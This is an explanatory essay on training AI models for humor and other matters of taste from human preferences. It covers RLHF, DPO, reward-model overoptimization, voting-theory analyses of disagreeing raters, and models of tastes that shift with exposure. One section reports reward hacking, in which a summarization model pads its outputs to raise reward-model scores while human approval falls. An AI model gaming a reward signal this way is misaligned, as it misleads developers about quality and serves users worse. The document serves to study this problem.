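# Training AI toward humor, beauty and other matters of taste when people disagree and their tastes change

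## How models are trained on human judgments of quality

Developers rely on human judgments to train AI models for qualities that no program can check, such as humor, beauty and good prose. People rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer, and training then changes the model so that it produces more of what those people liked. But people disagree about what is funny, tire of jokes they have heard before, and pick up new tastes from whatever is around them, which now includes the output of AI models. The usual training methods are based on the assumption that everyone shares one scale of quality and that it stays the same while people use the model.

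Developers use human preferences to train models when there is no right answer, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies a textbook on these methods. Writing a funny caption for a cartoon is one such task. With a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, and developers can make training examples without asking for anybody's opinion. They use the correct solution as the better answer and an incorrect one as the worse, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook.

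Every week, the American magazine *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 250 million reader ratings of these captions on a three-point scale: 1 for unfunny, 2 for somewhat funny and 3 for funny. The average caption scored 1.21, and the ten best in a contest averaged 1.82. Because that average is below 2, even the most popular captions typically received more "unfunny" ratings than "funny" ones.

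### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, using three steps that remain the standard outline for this kind of training.

First the researchers showed paid labelers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons, a kind of record called preference data. Next they trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number predicting human approval. It started as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of a word. Finally, the language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

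Labelers preferred summaries from the model trained on human judgments to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already applied the approach to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long rather than giving each an absolute score, because in some domains they found comparisons easier to give, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

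A comparison is a choice, though, and the reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two captions, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose caption A has a score of 2 and caption B has a score of 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

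Training uses people's recorded choices to find the scores. For each choice, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. If 73 of every 100 choices between these captions went to A, the best fit gives A a score about 1 higher than B's. The result is the same whether 73 people in 100 always prefer A and the other 27 always prefer B, or every person prefers A 73% of the time.

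Turning people's judgments into training pairs discards a good deal of information. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer one output, on a scale of five or eight points, and developers then usually reduce the mark to a win or loss. Zhang and colleagues built their caption pairs from average ratings, which don't show who found which caption funny, and used only pairs whose averages were at least three standard deviations apart. A win also means only that the chosen answer was better than the alternative shown, as Lambert points out, so both captions in a pair may be dull.

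### RLHF, DPO and best-of-N

RLHF changes the model itself so that it tends to produce outputs with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

Best-of-N selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. The model writes N captions for the same cartoon, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

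Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). RLHF with a KL penalty would ideally multiply each output's original probability by a factor that increases with its score. The old and new probabilities of two outputs therefore imply a difference in their scores, which DPO puts into the Bradley–Terry formula.

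### Why a higher score can mean worse work

The reward model only estimates what people like, so training a model hard to score well on it reinforces the estimate's errors as well as what it gets right. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

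A reward model can favor longer text more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A language model trained on those scores can raise its score by padding its summaries. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without producing the quality the score is meant to measure.

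To test the effect of stronger optimization, the same team trained a series of models against one early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the original model, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human approval.

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect with a stand-in for people. A large reward model, the "gold" model, supplied all the preferences. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimized against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N the gold score followed the curve

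R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this curve using results up to the best of 1,000 outputs, and it went on to predict the results up to the best of 60,000.

If a score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, picking the highest scorers selects for noise as much as for quality, and only half of the apparent gain is real. More optimization still never lowers quality in this simple model, so the model can't explain why quality falls instead of leveling off. Gao and colleagues conclude that the real errors must be more harmful than this kind of noise. One possibility is that heavily optimized outputs no longer resemble anything the labelers judged, so their scores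 are close to guesswork. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happens with captions, where a small change in wording can ruin the joke.

Collecting more comparisons improves the results of training against a reward model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% when the data grows 500-fold. Their theory also implies that how far a model can be optimized against a reward model before quality falls grows only with the logarithm of the data. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

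These problems arise even under ideal conditions. The gold model represents a single judge whose taste never changes, even in response to the outputs being scored. Even the reversed labels in the last experiment represented only random errors by that judge.

### Three assumptions about taste

A reward model's score depends on the request and the output, and on nothing else. Who is judging, when, and what that person has read before are all hidden context: they affect the judgment, but the reward model never receives them. Using such a score as the target for training therefore assumes that

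1. people share one taste, so one score per output can stand for everybody;
2. that taste is fixed, so judgments collected this year still hold next year;
3. the model does not alter it, so people go on liking the same things however much of the model's output they read.

Specialists know that these are simplifications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a single scalar reward and the absence of annotator effects among the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, which it says are often violated in practice. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labeling and afterward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, adds that a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can fit. DPO has the same problems because it relies on the same formula. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when labelers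 differ, the formula implicitly combines their votes, roughly by the Borda count, which ranks an option by its average rate of winning against the others.

Assuming that people share one standard of quality can do little harm even when it is false, as in the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues. Labelers there agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, partly because the team had trained them to judge as the researchers did. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Such training is reasonable when the researchers have decided what a good summary is, but it makes much less sense for jokes, which are meant to amuse people who never took the training. Stiennon and colleagues themselves warn against using researchers' labels as the standard for tasks on which people disagree about what the model should do.

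Disagreement is common even in general-purpose data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

### What an even split can mean

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, meaning mistakes that hide the true label, from signal, meaning disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience. With taste, developers also have to consider that a person's judgments can change over time. They should average out random errors, might serve different people differently where disagreement is stable, and need fresh data to keep up with changing tastes.

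Ordinary preference data does not show why votes are split. For example, two captions might each get half the votes, with equal numbers of votes collected on a Monday and a Friday. The table shows three extreme situations that would produce this split, and how often two answers to the same question would differ in each.

| Situation | Two people, same day | One person twice, same day | One person, Monday and Friday |
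|---|---|---|---|
| Random error: everyone chooses as if by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stable disagreement: half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Change within people: everyone chooses A on Monday and B on Friday | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no amount of anonymous either/or data can separate random error from stable disagreement, but that asking the same people twice can. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, is exactly half of the stable disagreement, which the paper measures on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is zero in the table's first row and 50 percentage points, the maximum, in the second. An even split can also come from people who have no preference but have to pick something. Asking them twice does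 not reveal this, but giving them a "no preference" button does.

The proof assumes that each person's taste is stable. If someone's taste changes between the first and second time they are asked, the subtraction counts the change as random error. To distinguish the two, researchers need to repeat the question at different intervals, because careless answers should be as common after an hour as after a month, while changes in taste take time to build up.

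Developers have tended to treat inconsistency as error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people choose between chatbot answers to questions they had asked themselves. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and a single repeat after three days cannot show how many reversals were mistakes and how many were changes of mind. The researchers then built and tested their reward model on only the "much better" comparisons. This is a sensible way to remove error, but it also removes evidence of any real changes in the weaker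 preferences.

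## What theory shows about averaging people who disagree

Even if tastes never changed and every rater answered honestly, a reward model would still have to give a single score to an output that some people love and others dislike. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with the same problem of combining conflicting preferences. Researchers have recently used it to work out which voting rule standard training follows and how poorly it can serve people.

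### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write how much a person likes an output *a* as *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is hidden context, such as the rater's identity or instructions. The reward model has to learn one score for each output from choices people made under many values of *z*.

They proved that, under ideal conditions, the scores rank outputs by Borda count, or average win rate against the others. The conditions are that developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally common, and each output can take any score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO follows the same order. The higher an output's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the original model.

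When the total penalty is at its minimum, each output's average win rate predicted from the scores must equal its average win rate in the data. Otherwise, moving that output's score up or down would reduce the penalty. An output with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so its predicted average is higher too. Ranking by score therefore gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

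### Four jokes

Suppose a model can tell four jokes: a dark one, an absurd one, a political one and a bland one. Its users fall into three equal groups. Each group loves a different one of the first three jokes and gets nothing from the other two, and everybody finds the bland joke passable.

| | Dark | Absurd | Political | Bland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of dark-joke fans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
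| Enjoyment of absurd-joke fans | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Enjoyment of political-joke fans | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Mean enjoyment | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Average win rate | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The dark joke gets a third of the votes against the bland joke, because only its own fans prefer it. It gets half against the absurd joke, because fans of political jokes like neither and split evenly. It also gets half against the political joke, where fans of absurd jokes split evenly. The dark joke's average win rate is therefore (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.44. The bland joke gets two thirds of the votes against every rival, so the reward model ranks it first, although it has the lowest mean enjoyment and is nobody's favorite.

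The developers would see no sign of a problem in the data. If the bland joke's score is 0.69 above the others, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that it wins 67% of the time and that the sharp jokes tie with one another, which is exactly how people voted.

Optimization then makes the bland joke more common. Suppose the original model produces each of the four jokes a quarter of the time. If RLHF multiplies each joke's probability by e raised to its score, the bland joke's share rises to 40%. If the penalty for moving away from the original model is one-fifth as strong, its share rises to 91%. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N draws, returns the bland joke 99% of the time with 16 draws.

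Telling everyone the bland joke instead of one of the sharp ones lowers mean enjoyment by only 0.33 points. A far larger loss comes from telling everyone the same joke, whichever it is, since mean enjoyment would be 10 if each group heard its favorite.

Ratings can avoid the smaller loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that scores fitted to numerical ratings by least squares converge to mean enjoyment, which would rank the sharp jokes first. But the rating scale must be wide enough to record the difference between 10 and 3. On the three-point scale for *New Yorker* captions, people might give their favorite joke a 3, the bland joke a 2 and the others a 1. The bland joke would then rank first, with an average of 2 compared with 1.67 for each sharp joke.

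### When disagreement changes the ranking

The Borda count can still rank outputs correctly when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it gives the same order as mean enjoyment if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every output. The four jokes don't meet this condition because opinions vary widely about the sharp jokes and not at all about the bland one.

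An output's Borda count can also be calculated by taking the share of the other outputs that each person likes less, counting ties as half, and averaging those shares. A joke gets the same credit from someone who slightly prefers it to its rivals as from someone who vastly prefers it. This is why critics say the Borda count favors bland options over distinctive ones that arouse both strong support and strong opposition, a criticism that Halpern and colleagues discuss in their survey. But ignoring strength of feeling also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome for everyone.

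A better way of fitting the scores cannot solve the problem in general, because comparisons do not contain enough information. Suppose half of the raters prefer joke A and the other half prefer joke B. If the first group enjoys A 3 points more than B, and the second group enjoys B 1 point more than A, then A is better on average. If those gaps are swapped, B is better on average, even though the votes are the same.

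The order can also depend on which outputs people compared. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, with two equal groups of users and three outputs, raising one output's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Similarly, if a model writes the same joke in twenty wordings, each counts as a separate opponent and affects the other outputs' scores. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to outputs that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

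Shirali and colleagues also tried the calculation on a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car, treating the four possible answers as competing outputs. The answer that won the Borda count ranked second or third in each of three political groups, and a different answer had the best mean score. Slightly altering how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. The researchers picked this question as an illustration and inferred strength of feeling from a formula. The example shows that such reversals can occur with realistic numbers, but not how common they are.

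Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions because they score every output with the same parameters, so adjusting the parameters to fit one comparison affects other comparisons. The survey describes a proof that such a model can score one output below another even when every rater prefers the first.

### Reasons to misreport

Raters can sometimes get a result they like better by voting dishonestly. Suppose 60% of raters like joke A best, then B, then C, and the other 40% like B best, then C, then A. With honest votes, B has an average win rate of 0.7 and A has 0.6, so B comes first even though most raters prefer A. If the majority falsely rank B below C, B falls to 0.4, C rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters with a stake in the trained model have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

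This tactic can backfire. If the fans of dark jokes falsely rank the bland joke last in the earlier example, the absurd and political jokes score highest, at 0.56. The fans of dark jokes then get 0 instead of 3.

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. This produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks outputs by how many other outputs they beat in a majority vote. Under this rule, A would win if people voted honestly, but in the four-joke example the bland joke would also win.

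### Predicting a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of ten score levels. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may be affecting people's judgments.

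The researchers tested the method on chatbot answers, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which criterion applied. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the question would not reveal the criterion. The method detected the hidden criterion. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it mixed the two.

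The researchers also used 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13% in the ten-level version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

The same caution would be counterproductive with humor. A pessimistic estimate for any sharp joke is 0, since two thirds of people get nothing from it, while the estimate for the bland joke is 3. A cautious system would favor the bland joke even more strongly. The method may still help developers find outputs that divide people, but not always, because the votes on the four jokes are equally consistent with the sharp jokes being divisive or not.

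### Distortion

In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, as a trained language model does. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much enjoyment a training method can lose by learning from comparisons. They divide the average utility of the best single policy, which developers could find if they knew exactly how much everyone enjoyed each output, by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, so a distortion of 2 means that some population could get half the average utility that the best single policy would give it.

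For the bland joke, the ratio is 3.33 / 3 = 1.11. If the bland joke were worth only 0.1 points to people but they still always chose it over jokes worth 0, the votes would be the same and the ratio would be 33.

Real people do not choose so reliably, and their inconsistency is informative: a person with a slight preference reverses it more often than a person with a strong one. Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between the two utilities multiplied by a number β. They call β the temperature. It measures how reliably people choose what they like better: near 0 they choose almost at random, and as β grows they become perfectly consistent. (A higher temperature usually means more randomness, so other researchers call β an inverse temperature.)

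If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning, which uses win rates instead of scores, achieves this limit exactly. RLHF without a KL penalty has a distortion above D and at most D squared. When β is large, D is about β/2, while RLHF's distortion is at least about β. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues calculate D for people who, 1% of the time, choose their least favorite output over their favorite. The other figures in the table follow from the same formulas.

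| Chance of choosing the worst output over the best | β | Distortion of Nash learning (D) | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

No method can beat D because strong enthusiasm has a limited effect on votes. Take β = 4.6, and suppose 2.3% of people value one joke at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value that joke at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When that joke is compared with another, the minority nearly always votes for it and the majority votes against it slightly more than half the time, and every pair of jokes ends in a tie. Yet the minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.023, against 0.0098 for each of the others. With many jokes and only ties as data, developers can only guess which joke has the highest average utility.

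The KL penalty can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case with three outputs, one of which dominates the comparisons but is almost never produced by the original model. The reward model's scores for the other two depend mainly on how they do against the dominant output. A tiny minority loves one of them, and that is enough to raise its score above that of the other, which the majority mildly likes. The penalty stops RLHF from making the dominant output common, so almost all the probability goes to the minority's favorite. In such cases RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, while the distortion of Nash learning stays within its limit D.

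In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the original model produces. If the compared outputs come from the original model and developers cap extreme scores, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. With a mismatch, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. According to the paper's lay summary, diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. Humor data may well have such a mismatch, though, because magazine readers wrote the captions in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, while a model trained on it writes its own.

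### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Scores can also fail when majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Suppose Ann ranks the dark joke first, the absurd joke second and the political joke third. Ben's order is absurd, political, dark, and Cleo's is political, dark, absurd. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer the dark joke to the absurd one, two prefer the absurd joke to the political one, and two prefer the political joke to the dark one.

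To match these votes, the dark joke would have to score higher than the absurd joke, the absurd joke higher than the political joke, and the political joke higher than the dark joke. No three numbers can do this. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three jokes the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair when the votes are two to one.

Cycles can occur between models even when everybody agrees about every output. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has an example with nine outputs of quality 1 to 9. Model X produces outputs 2, 4 and 9 equally often, model Y produces 1, 6 and 8, and model Z produces 3, 5 and 7. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. Ranking these models by a single score would hide the cycle.

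Nash learning keeps the win rate for every pair of outputs instead of reducing these rates to scores. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces an output, people choose the one they prefer, and the goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average. In practice, developers train the model against versions of itself. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, the solution is to tell each joke a third of the time.

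This also explains why the method's distortion is low. No policy beats the Nash policy on average, not even the one with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that policy would beat any policy that gave people far less enjoyment, so the Nash policy's average utility cannot be too far below the highest.

However, Nash learning does not help with the four jokes. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that when one output beats each of the others in a majority vote, it gets all the probability. The bland joke beats every sharp joke by two to one, so Nash learning would always produce it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two outputs, both RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty always produce it, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result.

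The method proposed there aims to produce each group's favorite output in proportion to the group's share of the population. Ideally, a model trained this way would tell each sharp joke a third of the time. Mean enjoyment would be 3.33, no higher than if everyone heard the dark joke, but every user would hear their favorite a third of the time.

### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of reward models, each with its own consistent ranking and a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the weighted share of reward models that prefer one output equals the share of people who prefer it. Six equally weighted reward models would be enough for the four jokes, with two for each group of fans to cover both orders of the jokes that group does not care about.

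Developers then train a separate policy on each reward model. They can show users outputs from all the policies, choose a policy that fits the user's stated preference, or choose one at random according to the weights. With the six reward models above, random choice would give a mean enjoyment of 3.33, while letting users pick their favorite could give 10.

The set can be small, however many people there are. To keep the average squared gap between the two shares below ε, the number of reward models has to grow only in proportion to 1/ε. Developers can also remove reward models that disagree strongly with most of the population, though this may worsen calibration by a limited amount. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. The researchers therefore build an approximate set by adding one reward model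 at a time to reduce the remaining error.

A calibrated set matches the votes but may still misrepresent the people who cast them, because very different populations can produce the same votes. In each population in the table, the bland joke gets 67% of the votes against every sharp joke, and the sharp jokes tie with one another.

| Population | Among people who choose the dark joke over the bland one, share who also choose the absurd joke over the bland one | What to serve |
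|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, each loving one sharp joke | 0% | Each group's favorite |
| Two thirds like the bland joke best and one third like it least, with sharp jokes in random order | 100% | The bland joke to two thirds, a sharp joke to the rest |
| Everyone slightly prefers the bland joke and makes random errors | 33% | The bland joke |

Reward models that fit the population in the second row would therefore be perfectly calibrated to votes from the population in the first row. A system that picked one of these models at random to choose each joke would tell the bland joke two thirds of the time to people who all like something else better.

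Developers could tell these populations apart by asking each person about two pairs and linking that person's answers. Earlier work surveyed by Halpern and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of tastes in a population. Asking people to choose the best of three outputs can also work.

### Guarantees for each group

If the system knows something about its users, it can serve them different outputs. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let developers name groups in advance, such as older people and coffee experts. Developers can't just train one policy for each group, because the groups can overlap. An older coffee expert would belong to both groups but can receive only one output. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave too little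 data for each policy.

Their method maintains a policy for every group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. Whenever a user compares two outputs, the method updates those policies and weights. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most D, the same limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite, and the KL penalty allows the system to serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

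The benefit depends on how users are grouped. If they were grouped by the kind of joke they loved, the system could reach the full 10 points in the four-joke example. Grouping them by age wouldn't help if age were unrelated to their taste in humor.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and measured enjoyment with ratings from people left out of training. For each method, they looked at the group that did worst compared with its own best policy. The average ratio for that group, where lower is better, was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which trains one policy for everybody, did worse than random choice for the worst-served group.

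This experiment used real tastes, but it had only four options, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at ratings they had set aside. The simulated choices always matched the ratings, except in ties. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, because D becomes infinite.

### When one policy for everyone is better

A single policy is necessary when the system cannot tell its users apart. It may also be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences, as Shirali and colleagues argue. Halpern and colleagues limit the number of reward models partly because extreme personalization could reinforce people's biases, isolate them in echo chambers and increase polarization.

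Sometimes people also have to share the output. A speaker at a wedding can't tell each guest a different joke. A bland joke might give every guest 3 points, while a sharp joke gives a third of them 10 and the rest nothing. The mean favors the sharp joke, but a rule that gives more weight to the worst off could favor the bland one. Some economists multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. With one person from each third of the guests, the product is 27 for the bland joke and 0 for any sharp joke.

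Comparisons alone do not support such rules well. At best, they can show how much more a person likes one joke than another, but not how much the person enjoys either. Adding 5 points to all of one person's utilities would not change that person's votes or which joke has the highest mean, but it could change which has the highest product. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of argument to defend the mean as the natural target for a single policy.

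The case for compromise is weaker for a chatbot, which usually writes for one person at a time. It can tell different people different jokes without making anyone worse off, if it can learn what each of them likes.

### How large the losses are for real tastes

Theorems cannot establish how much enjoyment people actually lose. Distortion describes the worst population that the assumptions allow, and real populations may be much easier to serve. The result for the four jokes also depends on its made-up numbers. If the bland joke were worth 9 points to everyone, it would be the best single choice, and serving each group its favorite would add only 1 point.

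The loss from serving everyone the same output depends on how much of people's enjoyment comes from private taste (stable preferences that others do not share). If people mostly agree about which jokes are good, personalization adds little. The loss from using the Borda count depends on whether the outputs that divide people are also ones that some of them love. Little is lost by passing over a joke that half of the audience finds mildly amusing and the other half finds dull.

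The calculations treat enjoyment as a number that means the same for everyone, but one person's 10 may reflect less pleasure than another person's 7. They also treat each person's tastes as fixed, so they cannot show what happens when people tire of a joke or grow to like it.

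## Models and simulations of taste that changes with exposure

Suppose a system can write in two styles and always shows a user whichever style that user currently likes more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user's liking starts at 0.55 for the first style and 0.45 for the second. What happens next depends on the exposure effect, the change in how much people like something because they have encountered it before.

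If each showing closes 10% of the gap between the user's current liking and 1, liking for the first style rises to 0.595 after one showing and 0.84 after ten. The system never shows the second style, so liking for it stays at 0.45. If each showing instead cuts liking by 10%, liking for the first style drops to 0.495 after one showing and 0.446 after two. The system then switches to the second style and alternates between the two from then on.

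The system therefore locks in on one style if exposure increases liking and rotates between styles if exposure reduces it. In the first case, chance can also determine which style the system settles on. If the user had happened to see the second style twice beforehand, liking for it would have risen just above 0.55, and the system would have kept showing that style instead.

Lock-in is hard to detect from the system's own data. Each time the system predicts that the user will prefer the first style, the prediction is correct and the preference is stronger than before. The data don't show how much the user could have come to like the second style.

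### How models represent the exposure effect

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, use the same gap-closing rule for systems that recommend content. They describe both a user's taste π and an item v as lists of numbers, one for each feature of the content. Each showing moves the taste a fixed fraction γ of the way toward the item:

new π = π + γ(v − π)

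The rule represents the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In a simulation with 1,000 items and γ = 0.1, a system that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew the user's taste to a single item. Random selection left the user without strong preferences.

The same researchers model hedonic adaptation, in which feelings drift back to a baseline. This drift can limit lock-in. If liking for the first style in the two-style example also moves 5% of the way back toward 0.55 at each step, it levels off at 0.85 instead of approaching 1. It would return to 0.55 if the system stopped showing that style.

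Satiation, a fall in liking caused by repetition, usually wears off. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) give each item a satiation level s that rises when the system shows the item and fades when it doesn't. Enjoyment is b − λs, where b is enjoyment without satiation and λ measures how much satiation reduces it. If all items have the same properties, the best strategy is to always pick the item that is currently most enjoyable, which cycles through them.

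If items differ, resting a favorite can raise the total score. In a case like one in the paper, a favorite joke gives 15 points when fresh and another joke gives 8. With λ = 8 and satiation halving at each step, telling the favorite four times gives 15, 11, 9 and 8 points, a total of 43. Telling the other joke third and returning to the favorite gives 15, 11, 8 and 12, a total of 46, because the favorite has had time to recover.

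In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate a feedback loop in which clicking on an item usually raises interest in it and not clicking lowers it, while higher interest makes a click more likely. They prove that under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing forever goes to an extreme, either positive or negative.

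Systems that predicted the user's interests better pushed those interests to extremes faster. A system with exact information about the interests was fastest, two systems that had to learn from clicks were slower, and random selection was slowest. The researchers suggest continually adding new items so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them.

Curmei and colleagues object to models in which interest grows without limit, because people don't become infinitely interested in anything. Jiang and colleagues say their results can be adapted to a bounded scale, which amounts to a reply. Still, the dispute illustrates that psychology gives only the general direction of an effect, and researchers have to choose the formula.

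### When people move away from what they dislike

In the mere-exposure model, people warm to whatever they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume instead that people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a taste p and an item q as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for the item is p · q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which runs from −1 to 1. After each showing, the taste becomes

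p + η(p · q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets the speed of change. If the user likes the item, p · q is positive and the taste turns toward q. If the user dislikes it, the taste turns the other way.

When the system keeps showing the same item, even slight liking grows quickly. With η = 0.1, liking that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.70 after 24 showings and 0.996 after 50. Liking that starts at −0.1 falls to −0.996 after 50 showings, so showing one item to everybody can split a population with nearly neutral tastes into people who strongly like it and people who strongly dislike it.

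Under these assumptions, a system only has to find something the user likes a little and repeat it to get high ratings. Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider the harder goal of serving people content they enjoy without changing their taste.

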